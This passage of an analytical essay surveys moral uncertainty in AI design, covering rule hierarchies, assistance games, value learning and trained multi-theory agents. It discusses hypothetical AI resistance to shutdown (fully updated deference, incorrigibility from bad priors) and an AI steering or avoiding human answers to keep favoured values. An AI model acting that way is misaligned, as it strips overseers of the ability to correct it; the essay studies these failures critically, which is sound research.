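With the first pair, the option ends up with a score of about 6.57 (exactly 46/7), and nobody had to decide which rule was right. Designers can stop at the first level where every rule leads to the same choice. If both views score the alternative at 5, they can stop after one level, because both verdicts are already above 5. If both views score it at 6, the rules disagree at the first level and agree from the second. If both score it at exactly 46/7, the rules never agree, but the two options are then equally good.

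With the second pair, the same option ends up with a score of 2, so the alternative that scores 5 now wins. Both processes converge, but they lead to different choices. Convergence settles what to do given a list of rules, but it doesn't show that the list is right.

Smaller changes to the list can matter too. If the cautious rule had given the higher score a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.4, the limit would have been 5.2 instead of 6.57. An alternative that scored 6 would then have won. The designers would have replaced uncertainty about the rule with uncertainty about the weights, and no one could tell this from the final figure.

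#### What the proof requires

The economist Philip Trammell proved that this kind of convergence happens under general conditions. As Tarsney summarises them, the agent must have credence in only finitely many norms at each order, and every norm must give a verdict in every case and score the options on a shared numerical scale. Every norm must also be "compromising", meaning that its score for an option lies strictly between the highest and lowest scores from the level below, unless those two scores are equal.

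The optimistic and cautious rules meet all these conditions. There are two of them at each level, they can score any option, they use the same scale, and their verdicts always fall between the two verdicts at the level below. The same rules also apply at every level, and a small change in the verdicts below never causes a large change in the verdict above. These two further conditions make the verdicts converge over the finite levels.

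Without such extra conditions, the gap can shrink forever and never close. Suppose each new level removes a smaller fraction of the remaining gap, starting with a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth, and so on. A gap of 8 then shrinks at every step but never falls below 4. Trammell's more general proof handles this case by continuing to transfinite levels, which come after all the finite ones. Mathematicians can easily reason about such levels, but a designer would need yet another rule for what the AI should do on reaching them.

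The minimum rule isn't compromising, because it returns the lowest score unchanged. Such a rule can determine the verdict in the limit even with very little credence. Suppose the averaging rule weights verdicts by credence, and at every level the designers give it a credence of 0.99 and the minimum rule 0.01. The averaging rule's verdict starts at 6, and its distance from 2 shrinks by 1% at each further level. The verdict is about 4 after 69 levels and converges to 2. This resembles fanaticism, except that the unlikely rule determines the result without enormous stakes. If the list also includes a rule that takes the maximum, the verdicts range from 2 to 10 at every level and never converge.

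These failures affect rules that philosophers take seriously, including two of the three on the designers' list. Tarsney points out that following the most probable theory isn't compromising either, since it returns one theory's score, and that picking the option most likely to be best doesn't appear to score options on a suitable scale.

The levels may still converge in such cases, but a small change in credence can then greatly change the verdict they converge on. Suppose the designers have a credence of 0.6 in the view that scores the option 10 and 0.4 in the view that scores it 2. At every level, they divide their credence between averaging and following the most probable candidate. If averaging has slightly more than half, the verdicts settle at about 7.87. If it has slightly less than half, they settle at 10. An alternative that scores 9 would be chosen over the option in the first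 case but not in the second, and no designer could be confident that their credence in averaging was on the right side of 0.5.

Where convergence works, it is attractive by Robinson's standards, because the AI doesn't have to favour one rule at an arbitrary level. But the designers must first be certain that every rule worth considering is compromising and uses one common scale, and critics of intertheoretic comparison reject that assumption.

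### An agent who needs guidance and a designer who ships one procedure

Much of the philosophical debate is about a person who has to act now and wants to know what is rational to do. She can stop deliberating when time runs out and change her mind later. If she is wrong, the responsibility is mostly hers.

LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) describes two widely acknowledged effects of replacing human agents with artificial ones such as self-driving cars: someone has to codify the response to morally difficult situations, and someone can think it through carefully in advance, which a driver in an unavoidable crash cannot do. Designers therefore have less excuse than the driver for stopping at the first rule that seems reasonable. But once the AI is running, it will apply the rule they stopped at in every decision until someone changes that rule.

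Designers also have to decide whose attitude to risk the AI should have. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. An artificial agent can act as a proxy for an individual user, or for the designers, distributors or regulators responsible for all agents of its type. She argues that the two standpoints support different attitudes to risk. From the user's standpoint, designers shouldn't make the agent risk neutral, because people often aren't risk neutral in their own choices. Designers, distributors and regulators would instead consider the combined effect of all the agents' choices.

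Ordinary risks illustrate the difference. One person might reasonably decline a gamble with an equal chance of gaining 3 and losing 2. But over 1,000 independent gambles of this kind, the expected gain is 500 with a standard deviation of about 79, so an overall loss is extremely unlikely and a designer should want the agents to accept.

This reasoning doesn't apply to moral risk. If the gamble gains 3 on one moral theory and loses 2 on another, all 1,000 results go the same way. If the theories are equally likely, the AI's decisions together have an equal chance of gaining 3,000 or losing 2,000. Making more decisions doesn't spread the risk, so designers can't justify an averaging rule over a more cautious one by pointing to the number of decisions a governing AI will make.

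Tarsney's argument is about whether any norm makes an option rationally permissible, but designers can ask instead whether one procedure they could build would do better than another. They can answer that for some pairs of procedures without reaching the top of the hierarchy, just as both rules in the example rank 7.6 and 5.2 above 5. An AI that learns its values from people doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose the learning method.

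An AI that pursues a single theory also relies on a choice of rule, because its designers chose "follow one theory" over all the other available procedures. A citizen who disagrees can ask why they stopped there. If they answer that every stopping point is arbitrary, they give her no reason to prefer theirs.

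## Letting the AI learn the inputs from people

Designers could have the AI learn the right values from what people say and do, instead of supplying every input themselves. They would then have to specify only a prior and a model of how values affect behaviour. The prior is the credence the AI gives to each possible value function (a function that assigns a number to every outcome) before it sees any evidence. The behaviour model gives the probability that people would act as they do if a given value function were the true one.

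A prior and a link together form a meta-level value function, which specifies what is valuable in each way the world might be. In an online article also titled *Moral uncertainty*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine an agent for which eating cake is worth €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 if he didn't. This agent has a reason to study political history, just as a governing AI would have a reason to study people.

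Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, has such an agent choose the action a with the highest value of

Σ P(w | e, a) × [ Σ u(w) × P(u is correct | w) ]

The outer sum covers every possible world w, the inner sum covers every value function u, and e is the evidence so far. This rule also maximises expected choiceworthiness, but the credences now depend on facts the AI can investigate.

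### Assistance games

The main formal version of the proposal is the assistance game, in which a person and an AI act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. In the definition that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, use, chance draws the goal θ from a prior, and both players try to maximise

J = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ]

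Rₜ is the reward at step t, which depends on the situation, both players' actions and θ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards.

Such an AI can have a reason to let people stop it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice will agree 60% of the time, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

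Earlier researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10^400 possible structures the person wanted. With a simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built about 3%. Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. If the new assistant built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others.

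The researchers compared eight simulated people to find one to train the assistant with. After ten minutes, real people had finished 80% of a house. Simulated people who acted almost optimally had finished at least 99%, and the best imitations of recorded players had finished about 41%. The researchers chose a hybrid that combined imitation with planning, which had finished 75%.

They could make this choice because they knew the right answer, having drawn the goals from a collection of houses and shown each player a blueprint. Designers of a governing AI have no collection of true value functions to draw from and no known answer to compare the result with.

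### When the prior is wrong

A value function with a prior credence of 0 stays at 0 whatever people do, just like a theory left off a hand-made list. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives scenarios in which errors in the set of possible reward functions remove the AI's incentive to obey a shutdown command. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for assistance games.)

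Even a prior that doesn't exclude the truth can cause trouble. Neth changes the hotel example to make Rob more confident, expecting a value between −10 and 90, and to make Alice's answer sometimes misleading. Rob might mishear her, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, while booking without asking is worth 40. Rob therefore stops deferring once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The limit is very different under the original prior.

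| Rob's prior for the hotel's value | Booking without asking | Asking, if answers are always accurate | Asking is better if misleading answers are rarer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

Rob may be right to discount a surprising "no" if it has good grounds for its confidence. But designers turned to learning because they couldn't write down the correct reward function, and Neth thinks the correct prior is presumably as hard to write down.

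Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a case where the person has no way to correct the robot. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot knows that the person wants one of two shapes. At a certain point, the person's shape requires a block at the side, while the other shape could use a block at the side or on top. The robot assumes that the person acts as if building alone. When she places a block at the side, it raises its credence in her shape from b to

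2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.3, the result is only 0.46, so the robot builds the wrong shape. Placing a block on top would lead to the same mistake. If the robot starts with a credence above 2/3 in the wrong shape, nothing the person does on that turn can prevent the mistake.

The problem disappears if the robot assumes that the person chooses her moves partly to inform it, because it then interprets a block at the side as a deliberate signal. So a better model of the person can make up for a bad prior, but designers have to supply that model too.

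### When the model of human mistakes is wrong

Suppose a society has twice voted down a proposal to expand, and its AI starts with the credences from the resource decision. The designers assume that people would vote down such a proposal 20% of the time if they held total-welfare values, 80% if they held bounded-value ones and 50% if they held the rights view. If the AI treats the votes as independent evidence, its credences become 0.06 for total welfare, 0.86 for bounded value and 0.08 for the rights view. Preserve then beats Mix by 0.87 to 0.72 on the 0-to-1 scales.

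But perhaps people who care about total welfare would often vote against expansion because change frightens them. If the designers raise the 20% to 60%, the same two votes give credences of 0.37, 0.58 and 0.05, and Mix beats Preserve by 0.68 to 0.59. The designers can't determine from the votes which percentage is right.

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general result of this kind. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The AI sees only the behaviour, p(R). Even if it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, very different pairs fit equally well:

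| How the person plans | What the person values |
|---|---|
| Acts this way whatever the values are | Nothing: every action is worth 0 |
| Always picks the most valuable action | Whatever the person does is worth 1, anything else 0 |
| Always picks the least valuable action | Whatever the person does is worth −1, anything else 0 |

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and by that measure the preference doesn't help. In any reasonable programming language, the three pairs in the table are about as short as any pair that fits the behaviour. Any sensible account of a person's values and biases also has an opposite that reverses both, fits equally well and is about as short.

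They also argue, without proving it, that a sensible account is longer than the pairs in the table. For instance, it would have to record why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If so, an AI that preferred simpler accounts would prefer a wrong one. If the AI makes no assumptions about how people plan, then whatever it does, some value function fits people's behaviour and makes the AI's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

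The theorem leaves open the possibility of learning values. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person has gone wrong, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation. Designers could program such "normative assumptions" into the link. Few people would object to ruling out the possibility that people always do the opposite of what they want. But reasonable people will disagree about whether a society that votes against expansion is content or frightened.

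*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) takes a more optimistic view, arguing that an AI can infer values it has never observed from ones it knows. If Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine helps, she probably values being vaccinated. In the same way, an AI could infer from people's other values that they don't want a large-scale catastrophe. This is plausible, but it relies on the normative assumption that people value the means to their ends. This kind of inference is also less useful for disputes about ends, such as whether more lives are always better.

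More observation can't settle a question if both answers predict the same observations. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof that any method relying only on passive observation must then fail at least half the time in one of the two cases. Experiments or reliable statements of preference can help. A governing AI could let one region try expansion and see how people there respond, although it would still need to judge how much people come to like whatever they get.

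### How much behaviour reveals

People are also still learning what they value. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, asked what an observer can infer from someone whose choices improve with experience. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option the person prefers but not the strength of that preference, which an AI needs to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For example, someone who always chooses Mix might value Mix at 1 and everything else at 0, or might value all three options equally.

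It can recover them under the stronger assumption of Boltzmann rationality, that people choose each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value). The larger β is, the more consistently people choose the better option. Suppose someone choosing between Mix and Preserve picks Mix 73% of the time. If β is 1, Mix is worth 1 unit more to that person, but if β is 2, it is worth only half a unit more.

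*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats an error in β, the parameter for how consistently people choose, as mild because it only rescales the learned reward. That is true when the AI serves one person, since rescaling doesn't change the ranking of options. But a governing AI that added up citizens' learned values would give twice the weight to anyone who was twice as consistent as the designers assumed. The problem of putting people's values on a common scale would therefore return, hidden in the choice of β.

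The same work finds that if a slightly different reward function explains a person's behaviour, the learned values carry over to new situations about as well as the person's own would. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that inferences from behaviour to values are highly sensitive to many plausible errors in the assumed model of behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that none of the three standard models, including Boltzmann rationality, is robust to small perturbations. These findings are compatible because the first assumes that the person's behaviour fits a reward function close to the true one.

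A small error in the learned values can be disastrous if the AI pursues them hard enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. An AI could agree with them about the other three settings but value the crash at 1, and therefore cause it. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, a test that allows disagreement about even one state can let through an AI that seeks the worst outcome. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so to exclude such an AI the test would have to allow less than one disagreement in a million.

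The proof shows that such an AI could pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. It also concerns an AI with a single value function. Suppose the railway AI instead divides its credence between the human values and the faulty ones. Leaving both switches straight scores 0.9 on each, while the crash scores 0 on the human values and 1 on the faulty ones. The AI avoids the crash unless its credence in the faulty values exceeds 0.9. Its uncertainty therefore protects against the crash, as long as misleading evidence doesn't remove that uncertainty.

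### Steering the answer

An AI that learns its values by asking people may have a reason not to ask. In Armstrong's example, an agent has equal credence in two value functions, one that counts cakes as good and one that counts deaths as good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it has worked out that people will say cake if it asks them. If it asks, it will bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its credences stay equal and three deaths score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it causes the deaths.

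A governing AI could make the same mistake if it used the raw scores from the resource decision. Its expected score would be 48 if it expanded without asking, but only 10 if it asked and learned that the bounded-value view was right. If it expected people to give an answer that was easy to satisfy, it would have a reason to ask, and might word the question to get that answer.

The fault is in the link, because the AI can predict the answer without letting that prediction affect its values. Armstrong's remedy is to require that, given any fact h, no action a changes the credence the AI expects to end up with:

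E[ P(u is correct | h, a) ] = P(u is correct | h)

Designers must make sure that an AI that can foresee the answer "cake" already values cake, so that it gains nothing by staying ignorant. The same must hold for every fact the AI might learn.

### Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve

Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine an AI whose true value function is one of two, chosen by a coin toss inside a sealed box that has since been destroyed by explosives. The AI will never learn the result, so it acts as though it had one fixed value function that gives the two equal weight. More generally, an AI that expects no further evidence about its values will maximise a fixed weighted sum of the possible value functions, with its final credences as the weights. In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, michaelcohen (2023) infers that an AI's caution depends on how much it expects to learn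 about its values, not on how unsure it is.

If nothing people do is evidence for or against the three theories in the resource decision, the designers' initial credences and scales permanently fix the AI's goal. The AI will always expand if the designers used the raw scores and always mix if they used the 0-to-1 scores. It is still uncertain about the theories, but it has no more reason to accept correction than an AI built from the start to pursue the weighted sum of their scores.

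Designers therefore have to decide what human behaviour is evidence of. If they define the true value function as whatever people value, the AI can learn a lot, but it will also learn people's moral mistakes. If they define it as what is right, they need to say how closely people's opinions track the moral truth, and the AI can't check this by watching people. *The Specification Trap* (2025) also points out that assistance games assume people have a utility function, and that there may be no true one to find if human values can't all be weighed against one another.

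### Fully updated deference

Some researchers hoped that uncertainty would keep an AI willing to accept correction even if its designers had made mistakes. Yudkowsky objects that the AI may prefer to learn what people know and then act without further correction from them, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference.

Suppose an AI has equal credence in three value functions and believes that people know which one is right. If it picks one and acts on it now, it scores 90 if the pick is right and 0 otherwise, an average of 30. If it lets people shut it down and pursue the right one themselves, they will score 50. If it stays on and studies people until it knows which function is right, it will score 85 rather than 90 because of the delay. Shutdown is therefore better than acting now but worse than learning first, and since the AI can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown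 from the beginning.

Making people's behaviour less informative doesn't help, because their attempt to shut the AI down would then give it less evidence about whether it was making a mistake. The AI would also resist changes to its prior, just as an AI with a fixed goal would resist changes to that goal. Instead of specifying the right values, its designers would therefore have to specify a prior that leads to them.

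Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure what that colour is, so it has a reason to ask. But if its prior leaves only the colour open, no answer will make the AI reconsider the paperclips.

Ivan Vendrov replies that the argument conflates two problems. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI gives the true human value function a credence of 0, which even supporters of the approach would agree is fatal. Suppose instead that the true function is one of the three. If the AI is right that it can serve that function better by staying on, then by people's own values it should stay on. If it is wrong, the problem is its inaccurate beliefs, perhaps because developers selected it more for getting things done than for accuracy. Vendrov does not conclude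 that the approach is promising, since it may be very hard to build an AI with a good prior and accurate beliefs.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, responds that treating the bad prior as a separate problem misses why people care about the argument. Many researchers expect designers to get the prior wrong, and want an AI that accepts correction so that such an error isn't fatal. The fully updated deference argument shows that uncertainty about values can't keep an AI open to correction in the long run. Christiano allows that it might work for a while. He says Russell hopes that cognitive science can keep pace with AI, so that the best current guess about human values is always good enough to act on.

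Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doesn't find fully updated deference compelling either. In comments on michaelcohen's post, he doubts the approach for two other reasons. It is hard to write a prior that is sure to include the truth, and designers may get the link from values to observations wrong because it is "arbitrary and not a fact about the world". If they got it right, he would accept an AI that prevented people from shutting it down. He calls such an AI "aligned but not corrigible", meaning it pursues the right values but doesn't accept correction.

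All four agree that starting out uncertain isn't enough to keep an AI with a bad prior or a bad link open to correction. They also agree that an AI certain to learn the right values would not need to stay open to correction. I think this makes Christiano's point the most important one for a governing AI, because its designers won't know which of these they have built. Carey recommends looking for systems that obey a shutdown command as long as one small, verified module works, even if the prior is wrong.

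### Why pointing to values might still be easier

The best argument for learning is that a rule for finding the right values may be much shorter than the values themselves. A detailed map of a coastline contains millions of numbers, but the instructions for surveying the coast fit in a short manual, and a surveyor who follows them will record inlets that the manual's author never knew about. Similarly, designers might correctly describe how to learn from people even if they couldn't list everything people care about. A shorter specification would have fewer places for mistakes and be easier to check.

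The surveying manual works because people already know how coastlines affect instruments. Designers know much less about how values affect behaviour, and Mindermann and Armstrong's result means they can't make up for this by choosing the shortest rule that fits the behaviour. The rule has to include enough normative assumptions to separate values from mistakes, and nobody knows how many that is. If a few general assumptions are enough, learning could remove most of the error in a hand-written list, but the rule may be no shorter than the list if it needs a separate judgement about each bias and each culture.

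An error in the rule would also affect more of the AI's conclusions than an error in a single score. A wrong score for Mix on the bounded-value view affects decisions that involve Mix, while a wrong assumption about how fear influences votes affects everything the AI infers from votes. Designers can limit the damage by having a system without any power do the learning and by examining what it has learned before they let an AI act on it.

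## Building moral uncertainty into trained agents

A few research groups have built agents that choose actions based on several moral theories. To run these agents, they had to give every input a value, including those that philosophers can leave unspecified.

### Trolley problems on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2021, describes early experiments of this kind. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that earn more reward. The agents in these experiments faced versions of the trolley problem on a small grid, where a trolley moves one square at each step. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits one bystander. Otherwise it hits X people, with X varying between 1 and 10 from one episode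 to the next.

| | Trolley hits the bystander | Trolley hits X people |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

The utilitarian scores count everyone who is harmed, and the deontological scores count only harm that the agent causes. If the agent weights these scores by credence and adds them, it uses the switch whenever its credence in utilitarianism is above 1/X, where X is the number of people in danger. For ten people, the threshold is 0.1. But the deontological scores have no fixed unit. When Ecoffet and Lehman changed the score for causing harm from −1 to −10, which represents the same view, the agent behaved differently. The threshold for ten people rises to about 0.53.

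They therefore tried two rules meant to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever its units. In the first, Nash voting, a separate neural network votes on behalf of each theory. All the networks start an episode with the same budget, and at every step they can spend some of it on votes for or against each action. The agent multiplies the votes by the credences and takes the action with the highest total. (This is a different procedure from Nash bargaining. Its name comes from the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and training aims to bring the networks to one.)

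When an episode contained a single trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, however many people were on the track. Each network gained nothing by saving its voting budget, so it used all of it whether the difference at stake was one person or nine. When an episode contained two trolley problems, and the stakes of the second were unknown during the first, the networks sometimes saved votes for later, and the number of people began to affect the outcome. A governing AI would make many decisions, which should help make its votes reflect the stakes, but its designers would have to decide how long a budget lasts. Ecoffet and Lehman also suggest, but didn't test, that one network could steer the agent into situations that are bad according to a rival theory, so that the rival's network runs out of votes.

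A second environment added a compromise option, diverting the trolley onto a track with two people. The agent could also push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, or do nothing.

| | Push the man | Divert to two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly the best option on both theories when X is large, but Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artefacts. Each network was trained against one fixed opposing theory and learned to cast the votes that would defeat it, so the agent either pushed the man or did nothing. When Ecoffet and Lehman varied the opponent at random during training, the agent sometimes compromised by diverting the trolley.

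Their second rule, variance voting, takes tactics out of the process by computing the votes directly from the scores. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ Cᵢ × [Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)] / √(σᵢ² + ε)

Here s is the agent's current situation and Cᵢ is its credence in theory i. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total choiceworthiness, according to theory i, of taking action a now and then acting as the agent actually will. μᵢ(s) is the average of these scores over the available actions, and σᵢ² is their variance, averaged over the situations the agent encounters. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when, in every situation, all actions have the same score under a theory.

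Under variance voting, the agent chose the compromise when the two credences were fairly close. In a simplified version where the agent makes one choice and X is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, the formula favours diverting the trolley from ten people whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between about 0.14 and 0.80.

It also responded to the stakes, even in the first environment. This may seem surprising, since variance normalisation over only two options erases the size of the gap between them. But σᵢ² is an average over all the episodes, so the agent compares nine extra victims with the usual number. In the simplified version, if C is the credence in utilitarianism, the agent uses the switch when

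C / (1 − C) > 5.2 / (X − 1)

The 5.2 is the typical size of X − 1 in training (its root mean square). With ten people on the track, C must exceed 0.37. If the designers trained the agent on episodes with up to 100 people, the 5.2 would become about 57 and C would have to exceed 0.86. The threshold would rise because ten is small compared with the numbers in the new training episodes, even though the ten people and both theories are the same as before.

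The third environment gave the agent a way to trigger a "doomsday" event.

| | Trolley hits the bystander | Trolley hits X people | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Doomsday is the worst option on both theories, and the agent never chose it. Yet when doomsday was available, the agent using variance voting left the switch alone in many cases where it had used the switch before, while Nash voting was unaffected. Under variance voting, doomsday's value of −300 shrinks the other differences on the utilitarian scale, as Ruin did on the total-welfare scale in the resource decision. In the simplified version, this raises the credence needed to save the ten from 0.37 to 0.78.

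The designers could delete any option that is worse than some alternative on every theory. But Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a third theory that favoured doomsday would keep that option available, however little credence the theory had. They also considered picking a theory at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the credences. One step is enough to press a doomsday button, and a theory with a credence of 0.001 would have about a 63% chance of controlling at least one of the next 1,000 steps.

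### Choices in sequence

Philosophers usually compare complete options, while a trained agent takes one small step after another, and this causes two further difficulties.

In one environment, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. Lying makes no difference to the utilitarian scores and is a minor wrong on the deontological ones. Q-learning, a standard training method, calculates each theory's scores as if that theory will control every later step. The utilitarian score for lying therefore included a rescue that the deontological scores would later block. The agent often lied to the guard and then didn't push, which is worse than doing nothing on the deontological theory and no better on the utilitarian one. Ecoffet and Lehman largely solved this by training each theory's scores on what the agent would actually do next.

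The other difficulty concerns the scale. The formula takes the variance over the situations the agent gets into. Those situations depend on the agent's choices, which in turn depend on the variance. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case where this loop never settles. In their case, two theories have equal credence and disagree by 100 points, in opposite directions, about a first choice. That choice also determines which second choice the agent faces.

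1. Suppose the agent starts with the second theory's favourite. The second choice it then faces has a variance of 4 on the first theory and 100 on the second.
2. The first choice has a variance of 2,500 on both theories. Averaging the two choices gives 1,252 for the first theory and 1,300 for the second.
3. A lower variance makes for a stronger vote, so the first theory now narrowly wins, and the agent switches to that theory's favourite.
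4. This leads to a different second choice, where the two variances are the other way round. The second theory now wins, and the agent switches back.

An agent that chose each option half the time would be stable, and Ecoffet and Lehman outline a training method that they expect would find such a policy. The case is contrived, and the variances did settle in their trolley experiments, but a milder form of the problem arises in ordinary cases. Changing the credences changes what the agent does, which changes the variances, so Ecoffet and Lehman had to train another network to estimate each theory's variance at every combination of credences. This means the scale is no longer set independently of the credences. If a governing AI kept the peace for decades, war would gradually drop out of the average used to calculate the variances, and lesser evils would count for more under any theory that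 had been most concerned about war.

These experiments illustrate how the rules behave but don't measure their behaviour precisely. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once, and where the results were unstable, they published the plot they thought looked closest to equilibrium. Each agent also needed 10 million steps of practice. Szabo and Modgil warn that learning by trial and error can be disastrous in morally serious situations, so a governing AI would have to practise in simulation. Whoever chose the simulated situations would also choose the scale, as the example with 100 people shows.

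### Language models as the source of scores

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote their payoffs by hand, which isn't feasible for a system that must handle thousands of kinds of action. Later builders used language models instead.

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, trained separate models on utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based judgements and combined them by maximising expected choiceworthiness. On everyday cases with a common-sense answer, the combination was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 76.5%, 71.5% and 77.1% for the separate models. They gave the theories equal credence because philosophers support them in roughly equal numbers, and they tried no other credences. They normalised by variance over the options at hand because a representative set of options is hard to choose. With equal credences and only two options, this normalisation reduces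 the procedure to a majority vote among the three theories.

The improvement is weak evidence about moral uncertainty. The three models averaged 75%, and a majority vote among three independent judges who are each right 75% of the time is right 84% of the time, whatever they are judging. The models' errors could cancel in this way even if none of the theories were true. The "utilitarian" model also didn't learn utilitarianism, because its training data came from people who rated how well off the person described was, ignoring everyone else.

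The system that Yaacov describes is AMULED, which Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2026), in *AMULED*, tested in more detail. It starts with an agent that has already learned a task. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judges the agent's possible actions from five perspectives: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care and social justice. For each perspective it returns numbers between 0 and 1 that express its belief in each action. The system combines them into one number, f, and retrains the agent with the reward

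r = f − λ × D

where D measures how far the agent has departed from its original behaviour and λ sets the penalty for departing.

In one task, a robot crosses a room to fetch milk and should soothe five crying babies on the way without waking six sleeping ones. In the other, a car should avoid collisions and pick up grandmothers trapped in traffic. Dubey and colleagues ran each version 50 times.

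| | Crying babies soothed | Sleeping babies woken | Collisions | Grandmothers rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before moral training | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| AMULED | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 13.6 |
| Averaging the beliefs instead | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Majority vote instead | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Highest belief instead | 4.9 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 10.5 |
| Care ethics alone | 5.0 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 12.0 |
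| Consequentialism alone | 4.6 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| Mistral NeMo as the judge | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as the judge | 4.0 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 13.7 |

Combining the theories helped in the driving task, where the full system had fewer collisions than any single theory. In the milk task, care ethics alone did as well as the full system. The full system also did better than a model told simply to be "moral", which woke 3.0 babies and had 7.4 collisions. The choice of language model made the largest difference. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the small Llama model raised collisions from 2.0 to 16.1, whereas no change of aggregation rule raised them above 2.7. In these tests, then, bad scores did more damage than a questionable aggregation rule. The consequentialist judge may also have given bad scores, since it led to more collisions and fewer rescues than care ethics, with no obvious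 benefit to make up for them.

Neither task contains much moral disagreement. A robot can soothe every crying baby and let all the others sleep, and one trained on a reward that the researchers wrote by hand did so. The "human feedback" that AMULED outperformed came from simulated people who followed the researchers' rules. So the experiments test whether a language model can recover aims that the researchers already agree on.

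#### Inputs hidden in the design

Dubey and colleagues weighted the five perspectives equally and left other weights for future work. A designer could enter other weights in the prompt printed in their earlier paper, *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (2025), where the model is instructed to behave as an agent with listed credences, such as 1.0 for consequentialism and 0.0 for the other four. The experiments don't show how the model would behave if the credences were, for example, 0.48 and 0.42.

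The same prompt also sets the scale through a formatting instruction that the beliefs must sum to 1. Each perspective's beliefs therefore have the same total, whether the choice is trivial or a matter of life and death by that perspective's standards. Because the numbers express confidence that an action is right, a theory that gives high confidence to an action with a tiny advantage can outweigh one that slightly favours avoiding a disaster.

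The aggregation rule has a less visible effect. It comes from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors, and it gives less weight to a source that disagrees with the others. The disagreement between two sets of beliefs, m₁ and m₂, is

H((m₁ + m₂)/2) − ½H(m₁) − ½H(m₂)

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the beliefs are spread. Suppose two theories give Expand 0.8 and Preserve 0.2, while a third gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The first two don't disagree with each other at all, and each disagrees with the third by 0.28. If a theory's weight is inversely proportional to its average disagreement with the others, the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, although the designers set all three credences equal.

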